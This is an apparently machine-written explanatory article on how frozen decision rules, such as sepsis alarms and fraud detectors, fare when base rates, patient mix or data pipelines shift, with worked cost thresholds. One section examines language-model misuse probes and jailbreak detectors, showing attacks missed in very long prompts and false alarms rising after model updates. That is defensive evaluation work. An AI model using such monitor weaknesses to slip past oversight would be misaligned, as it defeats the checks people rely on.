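# Judging the fixed errors of a trained decision rule when its environment changes

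## Decision rules, their errors and their environments

A decision rule computes a score from the recorded information about a case and triggers an action when the score passes a threshold. Banks use such rules to stop suspicious card payments, and hospitals use them to call a nurse to a patient who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers train a rule by fitting it to past cases whose outcomes they already know, and hardly any trained rule is free of errors. Whoever puts a rule to use has decided, openly or by default, that its errors are tolerable, based on the cases in the training data. Patients and payments keep changing afterwards while the rule usually stays the same, so errors that were tolerable in one place and year may be intolerable in another.

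### From an input to a decision

If the cases are hospital patients, the input X is a list of numbers such as temperature, heart rate and age. In logistic regression, one of the simplest designs, the rule multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A neural network does far more arithmetic, but for a yes-or-no task it also produces a score. With a threshold of 0.25, a patient who scores 0.31 sets off the alarm and a patient who scores 0.19 does not. The weights are learned from the training data, but the threshold is mostly a human choice. Lowering it trades one kind of error for another, because the alarm catches more sick patients but also calls staff to more healthy ones.

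Once the rule is in use, the weights and the threshold usually stay fixed because people want to use the version they tested. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Software can keep learning from every new case, but *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes the concern that such an algorithm could drift away from the version the agency reviewed. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, calls an algorithm "locked" if it returns the same result whenever it gets the same input and does not change with use.

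Locking is still general practice for AI devices on the market, according to Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) in *AEGIS*. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 US authorisations of AI devices up to June 2026. Manufacturers can now ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance, but only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had such a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Manufacturers without a plan can still change their devices, but they generally have to go back to the regulator for a significant change. Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment for a substantial modification unless the provider defined it beforehand, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* sets out.

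According to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, the user of a locked algorithm can sometimes still change its operating point, which in practice means the threshold. A frozen rule is stricter because neither its parameters nor its threshold change after deployment.

### One alarm and 1,000 cases

Take an alarm that catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Its developers trained it where 10% of cases are positive, meaning that the patient really has the disease or the payment really is a fraud. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 are then positive and 900 negative, and the alarm sorts them like this:

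| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 caught | 90 false alarms | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 missed | 810 left alone | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix. The share of all cases that are truly positive, 100 in 1,000, is the base rate (in medicine, the prevalence). Sensitivity is the share of true positives that the alarm flags, 80 of 100. Specificity is the share of true negatives that it leaves alone, 810 of 900, or 90%. Both of these run down a column of the table. The positive predictive value runs along a row: of the 170 flagged cases, 80 are truly positive, which is 47%. Written out in terms of the other rates,

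$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})} = \frac{0.08}{0.08 + 0.09} \approx 0.47$$

The alarm catches 80% of cases, but only about 47% of its alarms are real. It correctly flags 80 of the 100 cases and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 non-cases. The 47% depends on the base rate, so it describes the alarm in a particular environment. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes sensitivity and specificity, by contrast, as generally stable for a given test, but this is true under only some changes in the environment.

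Accuracy alone is a poor summary of the alarm's performance. The alarm is right in 890 cases of 1,000, while a rule that never flagged anybody would be right in 900. Nobody would install such a rule, because a missed case and a false alarm seldom do equal harm. Nobody can judge the alarm's 20 misses and 90 false alarms without first estimating how much harm each kind of error does.

### Random and systematic error

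The confusion matrix gives the number and direction of errors but not which cases they fall on, so two alarms with the same matrix can miss very different patients. If the 20 missed patients are people whose temperature happened to dip just as the nurse measured it, the error is random, and an hour later the alarm would miss a different 20. If they are instead the sick patients who take a fever-lowering drug, the error is systematic, and the alarm would miss the same people every time. Its overall sensitivity of 80% would then be an average of 100% for sick patients off the drug and zero for those on it. In a ward where more of the sick take the drug, this alarm would have a lower sensitivity, even though its weights had not changed.

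Real systematic errors are usually less tidy. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that Daneshjou and colleagues tested skin-image classifiers on a diverse set of patients and found that they performed worse on darker skin and uncommon diseases. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) mentions a model for predicting hip fractures that turned out to rely on which scanner and technician had produced the image. Such a dependence can go unnoticed while the scanners stay in place.

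Quality engineers make a different distinction, between error that people allowed for and error that they did not. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) applies their terms to hospital algorithms. Common-cause variation is the predictable, unavoidable part of the error. In the paper's hypothetical example, the maker of a blood-pressure forecaster promises to be within 5 mmHg of the true value 95% of the time, and errors that match the promise are acceptable. Special-cause variation is an unexpected drop in performance because something in the system has changed. A systematic error can be of either kind. If the developers had known about the fever drug and written it into the instructions, those 20 misses would have counted as error they had allowed for.

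### Discrimination and calibration

The alarm's yes-or-no output is based on scores. The scores carry more information than the output, and they can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones, whatever the threshold. The usual measure is the share of all pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the positive case has the higher score. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Only one of the six pairs is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.5), so the measure is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Researchers call this measure the C-statistic or the AUC. AUC is short for "area under the curve", because the measure equals the area under a plot of sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at all thresholds.

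Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a rule gives a hundred patients a risk of 10% each, about ten of them should have the disease. Halving every score in the example above leaves the ranking unchanged and the AUC at 0.83, but scores that matched the observed frequencies would then be half of what they should be. A threshold frozen at 0.3 flags three of the five patients before the halving and one after it.

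This also happens outside toy examples. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year heart disease risk, which other researchers had tested on two million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the customary threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Anyone choosing by AUC alone would have picked NICE Framingham, which selects nearly twice as many men because it overestimates their risk.

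Calibration can also be defined more or less strictly. The weakest definition requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall event rate, so a rule can meet it while overestimating risk for some patients and underestimating it for others. The strictest requires the right probability for every possible combination of inputs, which Van Calster and colleagues call utopian. Most practical checks fall in between and compare predicted with observed risk across the range of scores.

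### How an environment can change

The environment of a rule is the joint distribution of inputs and true outcomes that it meets, together with the costs of its errors. Leaving the costs aside, write X for the input and Y for the true outcome. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

P(X) is how common each kind of input is, and P(Y) is in effect the base rate. P(X given Y) describes what positive and negative cases typically look like. P(Y given X) is the chance that a case with a particular input is positive, which is what a score is usually meant to estimate. The standard names for shifts depend on which of these changes and which stays the same.

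In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y given X) does not. For example, a hospital may start admitting older patients, while a patient of a given age with given readings is as likely to be ill as before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X given Y) does not. In influenza season, more patients have influenza, but the disease causes the same symptoms as before. In concept shift, P(Y given X) changes, so the same readings imply a different risk. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* notes that a model trained before vaccination to predict the risk of dying from COVID-19 would badly overestimate the danger to vaccinated patients.

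Which shift to suspect first depends partly on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines covariate shift only for problems where the inputs determine the outcome, and label shift only for problems where the outcome produces the inputs. Its example of the first is card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. An example of the second is a disease producing its symptoms. Later authors have mostly kept the probabilistic definitions and dropped the causal condition, but the condition is still a sensible basis for a first guess when an alarm begins to perform badly.

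The definitions are less clean than they look. Label shift nearly always changes P(Y given X) as well, a point that *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes in passing. Bayes' rule shows why. With π for the base rate,

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid x) = \frac{\pi\,P(x \mid Y{=}1)}{\pi\,P(x \mid Y{=}1) + (1-\pi)\,P(x \mid Y{=}0)}$$

and π is right there in the formula. When a disease becomes more common, the same fever is stronger grounds for suspecting it, though neither the disease nor the fever has altered. The name "concept shift" is therefore most useful for changes in P(Y given X) that a new base rate cannot account for by itself.

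Usage is also inconsistent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found published definitions of covariate shift that contradict each other, and their attempt to standardise the terms has only partly worked. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines label shift as above, while *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines it as a change in the labels while the input distribution stays the same. If P(X) is fixed and P(Y) changes, P(Y given X) must change too, so the second definition describes concept shift in the terms used above. A reader who meets "label shift" in a paper should check which distribution is assumed to stay fixed.

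Real changes also occur together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that shifts in both factors at once were rarer than the pure kinds, and considered them impossible to solve at the time. It is doubtful that they are rarer. In one case from Van Calster and colleagues, a model of coronary artery disease was built on patients of whom 31% had the disease, then tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. If the base rate had been the only difference, the predicted risks should have been too low, but they were too high. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) belongs to a line of work that models covariate and label shift together, partly because critics found the pure assumptions too narrow for ordinary tasks.

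The fourth source of trouble is a fault in the data pipeline, the sensors, forms, codes and software that carry information from the patient to the rule. Such a fault changes the recorded inputs while the true ones stay the same. If a thermometer feed switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a patient at 38.5 degrees is recorded as 101.3, and a rule that treats anything above 38 as a fever will classify every healthy patient as feverish. Real faults tend to be harder to notice. Finlayson and colleagues warn that routine updates to a hospital's record system can unintentionally change a variable's internal definition and so corrupt the predictions of a model that uses it. In the data, a pipeline fault can look like covariate shift or even concept shift, since the recorded inputs have a new distribution and a new relation to the outcome. The remedy is different, though, because someone has to repair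 the feed, and retraining the rule on Fahrenheit readings would only build the fault into it.

In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off a widely used sepsis alarm from Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, because it was raising false alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chairs the committee that made the decision, attribute the alerts to the pandemic, which had changed both the mix of patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Their explanation involves no change to the alarm. Freezing a rule guarantees that the same input gets the same answer, but not that those answers still suit the cases now coming in.

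Not every change in those cases matters. A shift is harmful if it raises the expected loss from the rule's errors above a chosen tolerance, and benign otherwise, however different the data look. A systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, cited in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, found that 81% were less accurate on external data and that nearly a quarter dropped by at least 0.1 in AUC. A drop that large would worry most users. For the algorithms with smaller drops, we can't tell from the review's figures whether the shift was harmful, because that depends on how many extra misses and false alarms occurred at the threshold in use and how serious each one was.

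## Which errors stay constant when the environment changes

Saying that a frozen rule makes "the same errors" after its environment changes can mean several things, and one can stay true while the others become false. This makes the extra misses and false alarms harder to count. Freezing guarantees only that the rule gives the same answer to the same input. The phrase can also mean that this answer is wrong as often as before, or that the alarm misses the same share of sick patients and goes off for the same share of healthy ones. A nurse who calls the alarm "no worse than last year" probably means that about the same share of its alarms are real.

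A little notation makes it possible to check the rest. Let D(x) be the rule's decision for input x, with 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag, and let η(x) be the chance that a case with input x is truly positive. A flag at x is then wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and a decision to leave x alone is wrong with probability η(x). Call this chance of error e(x). The familiar error rates are sums over all inputs:

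$$\text{sensitivity} = \sum_x D(x)\,P(x \mid Y{=}1) \qquad \text{specificity} = \sum_x \bigl(1-D(x)\bigr)\,P(x \mid Y{=}0)$$

$$\text{overall error rate} = \sum_x e(x)\,P(x)$$

D is the only ingredient that belongs to the rule. The others belong to the environment, and each shift changes different ones.

### When the disease becomes rarer

Label shift changes the base rate but leaves P(x given Y) alone. Both sums in the first line therefore stay where they were, and the alarm keeps its sensitivity of 80% and its specificity of 90%. Suppose a hospital installs it where only 1% of cases are positive:

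| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 caught | 99 false alarms | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 missed | 891 left alone | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is now 8 in 107, or 7.5%, down from 47%. Staff used to answer about two alarms for every real case and now answer about thirteen. The drop comes from the lower base rate, which freezing the rule does not prevent. A flag is eight times as likely for a positive case as for a negative one (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of disease by eight. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 8:9 at a base rate of 10%, but only from 1:99 to 8:99 at 1%.

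The alarm is slightly more accurate than before, making 101 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 110. It misses two patients instead of twenty, but almost all of its errors are now false alarms.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows a similar drop in software. It studies policies that let a machine-learning system act only on predictions that seem reliable enough. In one test, 6.25% of the requests in the evaluation pool fell outside the system's scope. When that share rose to 30%, the precision (another name for predictive value) of the unchanged policy fell to 0.753.

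Calling sensitivity and specificity stable properties of a test, as some textbooks do, assumes label shift. This assumption is demanding because patients with the disease and patients without it must each look just as they did before. If a disease becomes rarer because a vaccine prevents the mild cases, the remaining patients are sicker on average and easier to spot, so sensitivity goes up. If patients without the disease at another hospital have more fevers from other causes, specificity goes down.

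### When the mix of patients changes

Under covariate shift, η(x) stays the same for every input, and so does e(x). A patient with given readings is as likely to get a wrong answer as before. But the overall error rate weights each e(x) by how common the input is, and those weights have changed.

In the running example, we can illustrate the effect by assuming that there are only two kinds of patient. The 170 whom the alarm flags have a 47% chance of being ill (80 of 170), and the 830 whom it does not flag have a 2.4% chance (20 of 830). If the flagged kind becomes twice as common and each kind keeps its risk, the alarm flags 340 of 1,000 patients, of whom 160 are ill. Of the 660 it does not flag, about 16 are ill. Sensitivity rises from 80% to 91% and specificity falls from 90% to 78%, though neither the alarm nor the disease has changed. The predictive value is still 47%. Under label shift,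 by contrast, sensitivity and specificity stayed the same and the predictive value changed.

Real patients come in more than two kinds, so the predictive value usually changes too. Suppose the 170 flagged patients are 50 with an 88% risk and 120 borderline ones with a 30% risk, which again makes 80 true cases. If the borderline group doubles, the alarm flags 290 people, of whom 116 are ill, and the predictive value falls from 47% to 40%. A manager who looks only at such averages could conclude that the alarm had deteriorated, even though it treats each kind of patient exactly as it did before.

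Label shift leaves the AUC of the scores behind the decisions unchanged, because the AUC depends only on what positives and negatives look like, not on how many there are of each. But label shift does change calibration. Patients who had a 47% risk at the original hospital have a 7.5% risk at the hospital with 1% prevalence, and the frozen rule still gives them 47%. Under covariate shift, calibration is preserved but the AUC can change. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) connects this difference to the direction of cause and effect. In diagnosis, the disease usually produces the inputs, so a new mix of patients tends to be a label shift and the AUC stays stable. In prognosis, the inputs usually help to produce the outcome, so a new mix tends to be a covariate shift and calibration stays stable.

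The guarantee for prognosis holds only for a model whose probabilities are right at every input, a standard that Van Calster and colleagues called utopian. If a model overestimates risk for older patients and underestimates it for younger ones, the two errors may cancel in the training population, but they will no longer cancel when the share of older patients rises. Many alarms also fit neither description neatly. A sepsis alarm, for example, may use both fever, which the infection causes, and age, which helps cause the infection.

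### When the same reading carries a different risk

Concept shift changes η(x) itself. The rule still flags the same input, but a flag that used to be right may now be a mistake. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, whose spread left older models of heart disease risk miscalibrated. A man today may be at lower risk than his father was with the same recorded risk factors.

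Suppose a new treatment halves the risk of everyone the alarm flags and changes nothing else. The alarm still goes off 170 times in 1,000 cases, but only 40 of those patients are ill. The predictive value drops to 24%, sensitivity to 67% and specificity to 86%. The inputs and the number of alarms are unchanged, so detecting these drops requires finding out what happened to the patients. *Available Guardrails* makes the same point about reweighting, a repair that compares how common each input was before and after a change. If the inputs are as common as before, the comparison contains no information about what went wrong.

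### When only the record changes

Freezing a rule guarantees only that the same recorded input gets the same answer. After a pipeline fault, a patient may be recorded differently from an earlier patient in the same condition, and so get a different answer.

Changes in measurement can be subtler than the switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of troponin, a protein that shows damage to the heart. More sensitive laboratory tests now detect smaller amounts, so clinicians have to interpret a "detectable" level differently. The recorded outcome can change as well. According to the letter, more generous payment for treating sepsis led to a measurable rise in documented sepsis. An analyst who took the base rate from those records might infer label shift when doctors had mainly changed what they wrote down.

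The table sets out what survives each change when it comes alone.

| | Label shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift | Pipeline fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision for the same recorded input | same | same | same | same |
| Decision for the same patient | same | same | same | can change |
| Chance of error at a given input | changes | same | changes | can change |
| Sensitivity and specificity | same | usually change | usually change | can change |
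| Positive predictive value | changes | usually changes | usually changes | can change |
| Ranking of cases (AUC) | same | usually changes | usually changes | can change |
| Calibration | lost | kept if right at every input | lost | can be lost |
| Share of cases flagged | changes | usually changes | same if the mix of inputs is | can change |

The bottom row is the only one a hospital can fill in without waiting for outcomes, but it is a poor guide to all the others, as the history of one sepsis alarm shows.

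### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

In April 2020, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alarm, the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) gathered the model's scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They used one threshold throughout, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' data by the date of their first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that date, the hospitals held 10,159 patients and the model raised 953 alerts a day, flagging 9% of patients. Three weeks after it, they held 6,634 patients, 35% fewer, but the model raised 1,363 alerts a day, 43% more, flagging 21% of patients.

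The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21% partly because there were fewer patients. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have come to 14% of those who remained. In the first full week after the first case, daily alerts fell from 921 to 911, but the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 11% because the wards were emptying. Wong and colleagues say that cancelled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients can explain the rise in the share. But an emptier hospital can't explain the 410 additional alerts a day, which required more patients whose readings crossed the threshold.

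The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show whether the additional alerts were false. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the original alerts were real, which makes 191 real and 762 false. If all 410 additional alerts were also real, the predictive value rose from 20% to 44%. If they were all false, it fell to 14%. The total is 1,363 alerts in either case. The count also excludes the septic patients whom the model missed, so sensitivity could have risen or fallen.

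The pandemic could have produced more alerts in any of the ways above. More patients may have been truly septic, more may have had fevers, and a fever may have become weaker evidence of bacterial infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* gives the last of these as the reason for the shutdown. Wong and colleagues, who published four months later and share one author with that paper, say only that a shift of this kind could have been responsible. Their wording is better supported. More than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave died or moved to intensive care, so many of the alerts may have identified patients in real danger. Those alerts may still have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis. The nurses had good reason to complain of too many alerts, even if the alerts were no less accurate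 than before.

Earlier in 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found that it performed poorly, with an AUC of 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. Some of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as accepting Epic's analysis but objecting to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. A model's error rate can therefore change when the definition of the disease changes, even if the model and the patients stay the same.

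*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later tests of the first version of the Epic sepsis model ranged from worse than chance to quite good, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. Under pure label shift, where only the base rate of sepsis differs, the AUC would have been the same at every hospital. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients, in which case hospitals with more sepsis would also tend to have patients who are harder to classify.

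Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It has a different design and can be tuned to each hospital's records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still ran the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, and it outperformed the original at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92.

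Their results also allow a rough test of the label-shift assumption. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Among the patients in the analysis, sepsis occurred in 4.1% at Michigan and 1.8% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. At Michigan the specificity was 83% and the predictive value 13%. If only the base rate had differed, the predictive value at MetroHealth would have been lower, about 6%. It was higher, at 20%, because the specificity there was 96%. Each site had tuned its own copy of the model, so some of the difference may come from the weights. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that used another's threshold could have ended up with a very different sensitivity.

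### Classifiers on language-model traffic

Companies that run chatbots use similar alarms to detect people seeking help with things such as breaking into a computer network. Running a second language model on every conversation is expensive. A cheaper method is a probe, a small classifier that takes the chatbot model's activations as input. Activations are the internal numbers the model already computes when it processes a prompt. A probe produces a score and compares it with a threshold. Its developers have to train it on prompts that will never quite match what users send.

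Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report what happened when Google DeepMind trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. For the long prompts, the team surrounded requests with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Three of the designs did as follows:

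| Probe design | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (weighted average over all tokens) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Attention within a sliding window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The three probe designs perform nearly the same on short prompts but differ on long ones. Averaging the scores misses most attacks in long prompts, because an average over a million tokens dilutes the few that contain the attack. Taking the maximum score flags most of the harmless long prompts, presumably because every additional token is another chance for an innocent phrase to score high. The number of heads (parallel scorers whose results the probe adds up) also mattered, since a maximum design with fewer heads flagged only 7.8% of the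 long harmless prompts. The sliding window, which averages over ten tokens at a time and then takes the highest result, avoids most of both problems.

This is mainly covariate shift under the definitions used here. A request for help with an attack is still one when a code repository surrounds it, so η(x) has not changed, and neither has e(x), the probe's chance of error on any particular prompt. The attention probe would have missed most long attacks on the day it was trained, but its error rate could not show this because the training data contained no prompts of that length. A constant e(x) therefore gives little reassurance about inputs on which it has never been measured.

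In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from real users. For one detector, MTK, the false-alarm rate on the real users' prompts was between about 12% and 27%, depending on the underlying language model. These prompts typically looked different from the curated ones, a change that label shift rules out by definition, and specificity changed too.

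A change of environment can also lower an error rate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe whose threshold was chosen to flag at most 5% of difficult but harmless sessions. It flagged 5.4% of such sessions in the test set but only 0.6% of ordinary coding sessions. However, it caught 93% of the harmful passages in long test sessions and only 79% of harmful requests that stood alone, a format unlike the long sessions in its training data. Any error rates quoted for this probe therefore need to specify the kind of traffic they describe.

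A probe's inputs can also change when someone updates the language model whose activations it reads. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such updates by adding small disturbances to the internal representations that a toxicity classifier reads. The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than chance, while the classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently, and it seems that they do. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept both probe and threshold frozen through 16 updates of public language models, some of which they tested on more than one dataset. The AUC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 resulting comparisons.

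The false-alarm rate was far less stable. Shire and Kim had set it at 1%, and it at least doubled in 8 of the 9 comparisons in their first round. In the second round, which used other kinds of update and another input format, it doubled in 2 of 9 and fell by half or more in 1. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The updates had mostly shifted and stretched the scores of harmless prompts without changing the ranking much, so a developer who checked only the AUC would have missed the increase in false alarms.

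## The cheapest mix of errors for given costs and base rates

Whether a probe's users can tolerate a fifteenfold rise in false alarms depends on how much a false alarm costs compared with a missed attack, and on what fraction of prompts are attacks. A developer who knows both can calculate the cheapest mix of misses and false alarms that a set of scores allows, and compare the rule's actual errors with that mix.

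### The threshold for a single case

Take a case that has a probability p of being truly positive, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Write C_FP for the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN for the cost of a miss (a false negative). Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when

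$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} \le p\,C_{FN}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a patient is a 1/11 risk of illness, or about 9%. Of eleven patients with exactly that risk, one is ill on average. Flagging all eleven causes ten false alarms and flagging none causes one miss, which is equally bad. At any higher risk, flagging is better, even if most of the flagged patients are healthy.

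People who use this formula often don't know the cost ratio. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to a model that decides whether a donated kidney should go to patients in the usual order or out of sequence. The paper uses seven cost ratios, chosen in advance, from 0.1 to 9, which give thresholds from 91% down to 10%.

The probability p already contains the base rate. To see what a new base rate does, it helps to take it out again. The likelihood ratio of an input is how much more typical it is of positive cases than of negative ones, P(x given Y = 1) divided by P(x given Y = 0). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive are the base-rate odds times this ratio. With π for the base rate, the condition for flagging becomes

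$$\frac{P(x \mid Y{=}1)}{P(x \mid Y{=}0)} \ge \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}$$

If misses are ten times as costly as false alarms, the cut-off at a base rate of 10% is 9 × 1/10 = 0.9, so even readings slightly more typical of healthy patients than of sick ones justify an alarm. At a base rate of 1% the cut-off is 9.9, so the readings must be about ten times as typical of sick patients as of healthy ones. The cut-off depends only on the product of the odds against disease and the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. A hospital where the odds of disease are one-eleventh as high should therefore keep its old cut-off only if a miss there costs eleven times as much relative to a false alarm.

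### When correct decisions have costs too

Catching a sick patient takes staff time and treatment, so correct decisions are seldom free. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives each of the four outcomes its own cost:

| | Truly negative | Truly positive |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | c₀₀ | c₀₁ (miss) |
| Flagged | c₁₀ (false alarm) | c₁₁ |

The same comparison of expected costs then gives the threshold

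$$p^* = \frac{c_{10}-c_{00}}{(c_{10}-c_{00})+(c_{01}-c_{11})}$$

Elkan requires a wrong decision to cost more than the right one for the same case (c₁₀ > c₀₀ and c₀₁ > c₁₁). If flagging a healthy patient cost no more than leaving them alone, the best policy would be to flag everybody.

A table of costs can meet this requirement and still be wrong. Elkan's example is a public dataset of German loan applications, which came with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for either correct decision. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two costs of refusing must be equal. Elkan shows the error by comparing two groups of four customers. In the first, the bank lends to one defaulter and one good customer and refuses one of each. It loses 5 and earns 1, for a net loss of 4. In the second,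 all four customers get loans and repay them, so the bank earns 4. The bank is 8 better off with the second group, but the published costs total 6 for the first group and 0 for the second, a difference of only 6.

The published costs do lead to the right decision, which is to refuse anyone with a default risk of at least 1/6. That threshold depends only on differences within a column, and those are correct. The totals are wrong, and this matters more once the environment changes, because comparing a rule's cost in two populations requires totals.

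Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraud is worth $20 to the bank, refusing an honest customer costs it $20, approving an honest payment earns 2% and approving a fraud loses the full amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment once the risk of fraud reaches about 40%. The threshold falls to about 15% for a $100 payment and under 4% for a $1,000 payment. If customers start making larger payments, a single fixed threshold that used to be about right will let through too much fraud, even if the model still estimates the risk of each payment correctly.

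### What the alarm costs at different base rates

Suppose that for the alarm in the running example, a false alarm costs 1 unit, a miss costs 10, and correct decisions cost nothing. At a base rate of 10%, the 20 misses per 1,000 cases cost 200 and the 90 false alarms cost 90, for a total of 290. To be useful, an alarm has to cost less than both flagging nobody and flagging everybody, since neither policy needs an alarm.

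| Base rate | Cost of the frozen alarm | Flag nobody | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 290 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 1% | 119 | 100 | 990 |
| 40% | 860 | 4,000 | 600 |

When 10% of patients are sick, using the alarm is far cheaper than sending a nurse to everybody or to nobody. At 1%, the alarm causes 2 misses and 99 false alarms per 1,000 cases, and sending a nurse to nobody would be slightly cheaper. At 40%, the alarm misses so many sick patients that sending a nurse to everybody is cheaper.

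When the disease became rarer, the cost of the alarm fell from 290 to 119 because there were fewer sick patients to miss. The shift counts as benign because the expected loss went down, yet it made a valuable alarm worse than no alarm. The total cost alone doesn't show this, so the alarm also has to be compared with the alternatives at the new base rate. Leaving out a cost common to every sick patient, caught or missed, makes the totals wrong but doesn't change the differences between policies at one base rate.

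The range of base rates in which the alarm is worth having follows from the same costs. It beats flagging nobody when the misses it prevents are worth more than the false alarms it causes, and it beats flagging everybody when the false alarms it avoids are worth more than its misses. In terms of the base-rate odds,

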